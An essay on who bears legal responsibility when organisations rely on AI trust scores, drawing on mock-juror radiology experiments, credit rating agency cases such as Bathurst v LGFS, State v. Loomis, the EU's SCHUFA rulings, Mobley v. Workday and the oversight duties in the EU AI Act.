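P(harm) × P(blame | harm)

Suppose a committee must choose between two AI systems. The one with the better trust score has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and the other has a 7% chance, as the committee's own tests suggest. If the committee faced the same odds of blame after a harm as the radiologist, 50% for agreeing with the score and 75% for departing from it, its risk of being blamed would be 5% with the better-scored system and 5.25% with the safer one. The committee would reduce its risk of blame by departing from the score only if the other system's chance of harm were more than a third lower.

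Real committees may face quite different odds, and the mock jurors heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate. But this calculation is at least consistent with Albright's finding that Kentucky judges released more defendants after a law added a recommendation, even though the judges knew nothing new about the risk.

A trust score matters legally when a company deploys a system, and a good score mainly protects the people who approved the deployment. A company that refuses a highly rated system causes no visible accident, so nobody is likely to sue it for refusing.

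In the radiology experiments, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced blame. In the case where the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third. Bernstein believes that many people assume AI is nearly perfect, and that learning its error rates corrects this assumption and makes them more sympathetic to doctors who disagree with the AI.

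The other change was in how the radiologist worked. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, while 53% blamed one who had read it twice. A deployment committee could apply both ideas by publishing a score's error rates and recording its own tests of the system. Neither is certain to keep working, because views of AI and human liability are changing quickly, according to Bernstein in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

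### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on them and paid less attention to a design that had left them little practice in flying by hand at that height and then suddenly required them to do it.

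Her cases show how this can happen, but not how often. They also conflict with the experiments less than they seem to. Even when the AI had missed the same bleed, half of the mock jurors held the radiologist liable, so agreement with a machine reduces blame without removing it. The jurors were also asked only about the radiologist, so the experiment could not show how much they would have blamed the hospital or the AI's developer.

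A score could protect the executives who made using it company policy while leaving a junior employee exposed. For example, an analyst might sign off 40 rated systems a week without the time to test them or the authority to refuse one. If a system failed, the record would show that the analyst had approved it.

### Raters and the defence that a score is an opinion

American credit rating agencies have long argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, and that the First Amendment protects it like a newspaper editorial. This argument has worked best for ratings published to the general public. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a Colorado school district's claim against Moody's, which had published a negative outlook on the district's bonds without being hired to rate them. The court held that the statement was too vague to prove false.

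The defence is weaker for ratings with a small audience. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a New York federal judge refused to dismiss claims over ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors. If courts treated AI scores similarly, an assessor would have more protection for a grade on a public leaderboard than for a report it sold privately to one buyer. In either case, a specific factual claim, such as having run 1,000 test prompts, would be harder to defend as opinion.

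Rule 436(g) of the SEC, the markets regulator, also exempted the ratings of recognised agencies from liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a protection that accountants did not have. Section 11 lets investors sue an expert whose false statement appears, with the expert's consent, in the documents that register a security for public sale. Investors do not have to prove that the expert meant to deceive anyone.

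In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress repealed the rule that exempted rating agencies from liability for ratings in registration documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings in these documents. SEC rules required the ratings for securities built from loans, so issuers of those securities could not go ahead. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside MBS & ABS* (2010) reported that the SEC responded by letting these issuers leave the ratings out for six months. That November, the SEC extended the permission indefinitely. Investors gained little from the repeal because the agencies could avoid the new liability by withholding their consent.

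Governments have had more success suing rating agencies than many private investors have. The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013 over its ratings of mortgage products. S&P argued that its public statements about its own objectivity were "puffery", the vague boasting that no sensible buyer relies on, but the judge let the case continue. In 2015 S&P settled by agreeing to pay $1.375 billion to the department and a group of states, so the court never ruled on whether S&P was liable.

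### How an Australian court held a rating agency liable

In Australia, a group of local councils won a judgment in a similar dispute. They had bought Rembrandt notes, which S&P had rated AAA. The notes earned money by insuring investors in large companies against default, and could take on up to 15 times as much exposure as the councils had invested. They were designed to increase their exposure after a loss. If their value fell below 10% of the original investment, the notes would close and the councils would lose nearly everything.

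According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), a financial product had to fail in fewer than 0.728% of simulations, or 728 out of 100,000, to earn S&P's highest grade, AAA. ABN Amro, the bank that invented the product, knew this limit, employed two former S&P staff and worked out in advance which assumptions would produce a pass. At least one person at S&P thought the bank had effectively "gamed" the model, intentionally or not.

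The most important assumption was volatility, meaning how sharply the price of default insurance moved. The true average was about 28%, but ABN Amro told S&P in five written messages that it was 15%. S&P could easily have calculated the figure but did not. S&P had used 35% for another product linked to the same prices, and at that level this product would not have earned AAA under the bank's other assumptions.

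S&P also had to assume how much income the insurance would bring in. It modelled one year of low prices followed by nine years at twice that level. With two low years, the product would not have qualified for AAA. The judge found no rational basis for the choice except that it allowed the product to pass. By the time S&P rated the Rembrandt notes, prices had fallen further. S&P reused results from a month earlier, although the notes would have failed at the current price even with all the other generous assumptions.

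The judge, Jayne Jagot, found that no reasonably competent agency could have assigned the rating in this way. Even if a rating is an opinion, a AAA rating also implied that S&P had formed that opinion on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care, which was untrue.

S&P appealed, but three judges unanimously upheld the findings that it had breached a duty of care to investors and had misled them (Jones Day, *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals*, 2014). S&P owed this duty mainly because it knew that potential investors would rely on its opinion, according to UNSW's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*. The councils could recover their losses even though they had no contract with S&P and had not paid for the rating.

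Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* explains that the bank that created the product and the dealer that resold it were liable along with S&P. At trial, the dealer had to pay a third of the $16 million in damages, according to Money Management's *LGFS happy with ‘Rembrandt notes’ court decision* (2012), though the appeal court later revisited how the parties should divide the damages. The dealer's insurance covered its share.

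An AI assessor that accepts a vendor's figures without checking them would repeat S&P's mistake. If it also promotes its grades as a basis for procurement, it would find it hard to deny knowing that buyers rely on them. But CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* notes that a duty of care is much harder to establish when investors can assess the risk themselves or afford advisers, or when the product is fairly simple. A large company with its own security team might therefore lose a case that a small town council would win.

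### People who rely on a score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far a judge may rely on a score whose formula is secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting itself. The trial judge mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company would not reveal how it weighted his answers.

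The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges about its limits, including the secrecy of its method and concerns about its accuracy for minority offenders.

This formally leaves responsibility with the judge, but it is hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score and had used it only to corroborate his view. If so, the score added authority to a decision he had already made. But an appeal court would have no way to tell if he was mistaken about the score's influence on him. The warnings may not help much either, since telling people to verify an automated aid made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator experiment.

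The European Union's Court of Justice took a different approach in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. European data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

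The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The test is what the lender does in practice, so a human signature is not enough to rule out an automated decision if the signer nearly always follows the score.

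In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that people in the customer's position have a right, which Loomis lacked, to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

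Neither European ruling directly covers a trust score for an AI model, because a model is not a person with data protection rights. The rulings matter once a company uses the model to make decisions about people. A bank that buys a highly rated lending model still has to explain why it refused a particular applicant, and it cannot do so just by citing the model's rating.

### Vendors that take part in decisions

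*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor whose software screens job applicants for other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that employers had rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, although Workday had never been his prospective employer.

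In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the central claims against Workday to continue. She reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others to its software. A company that supplies a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because it takes no part in choosing candidates. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Neither order decided whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

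If the agency theory succeeds, it will make another party responsible, but the employer will remain responsible for its own hiring. The theory would probably not apply to a firm that only graded the software. Such a firm does not reject applicants, and the people harmed may never have seen its grade.

European product liability law will also reach more vendors. New rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover property damage, lost data and injury, for example from a faulty medical system. They do not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a wrongly rejected job applicant could not use them.

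### Duties that stay with the deployer

Bank supervision offers a precedent for holding organisations responsible for the purchased systems they use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on model risk. It told banks to apply the same basic principles to vendors' models as to their own, even where the vendor kept the code secret. American regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026.

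Under that text, a bank should get evidence from the vendor about how the model works, where it has been tested and its limits. It should then validate the model for its own use, record and justify any adjustments, and compare predictions with actual outcomes. If the bank cannot inspect the code, it should rely more on tests of the model's outputs. It also needs enough in-house knowledge to manage if the vendor closes or withdraws support. A certificate could supply some of the evidence but could not replace the bank's own validation.

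This approach is expensive, and a small company would struggle to copy it. Guidance of this kind gives examiners grounds to question a bank during supervision, but it does not let a customer sue the bank.

The European Union's AI Act divides duties for human oversight between providers and deployers. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, must design them so that people can oversee them, including by ignoring or reversing an output. The Act explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply to such uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

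Awareness of the bias helps modestly, since explaining it to Skitka's students reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes. The requirement that overseers have authority may matter more, because it rules out anyone who can only approve outputs. A regulator could test both by asking how often overseers have reversed an output and by giving them cases with known errors.

### Where responsibility can disappear

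Suppose an American employer buys a screening tool with a B grade, and the tool unfairly rejects older applicants. The grade is not a defence under discrimination law, which can apply even if nobody intended to discriminate. The vendor may also be liable if courts accept the theory in *Mobley*. The rater is the hardest to hold liable. The employer might sue it for a careless assessment, and would have a better chance under the reasoning in *Bathurst* than under American decisions that treat ratings as opinion. The rejected applicants have no obvious claim against the rater.

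Discrimination law and the bank guidance keep responsibility with the deployer because they impose a duty whatever the score. The SCHUFA ruling closes a gap that such rules can leave by making the scoring company answerable when the user has in effect handed over the decision. By contrast, *Loomis* can leave neither party responsible, because the judge can cite a score without being able to explain it, and the company that could explain it does not have to.

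Contracts between businesses can leave a similar gap. If a vendor limits its liability to a year's fees and the assessor disclaims responsibility for reliance on its grade, the deployer bears almost all of any loss, regardless of what the sales material implied. The deployer could ask the assessor to accept liability for careless work on a specified version of the system. An assessor may have good reasons to refuse, such as the cost of insurance, but the deployer should then rely less on its grade for protection.
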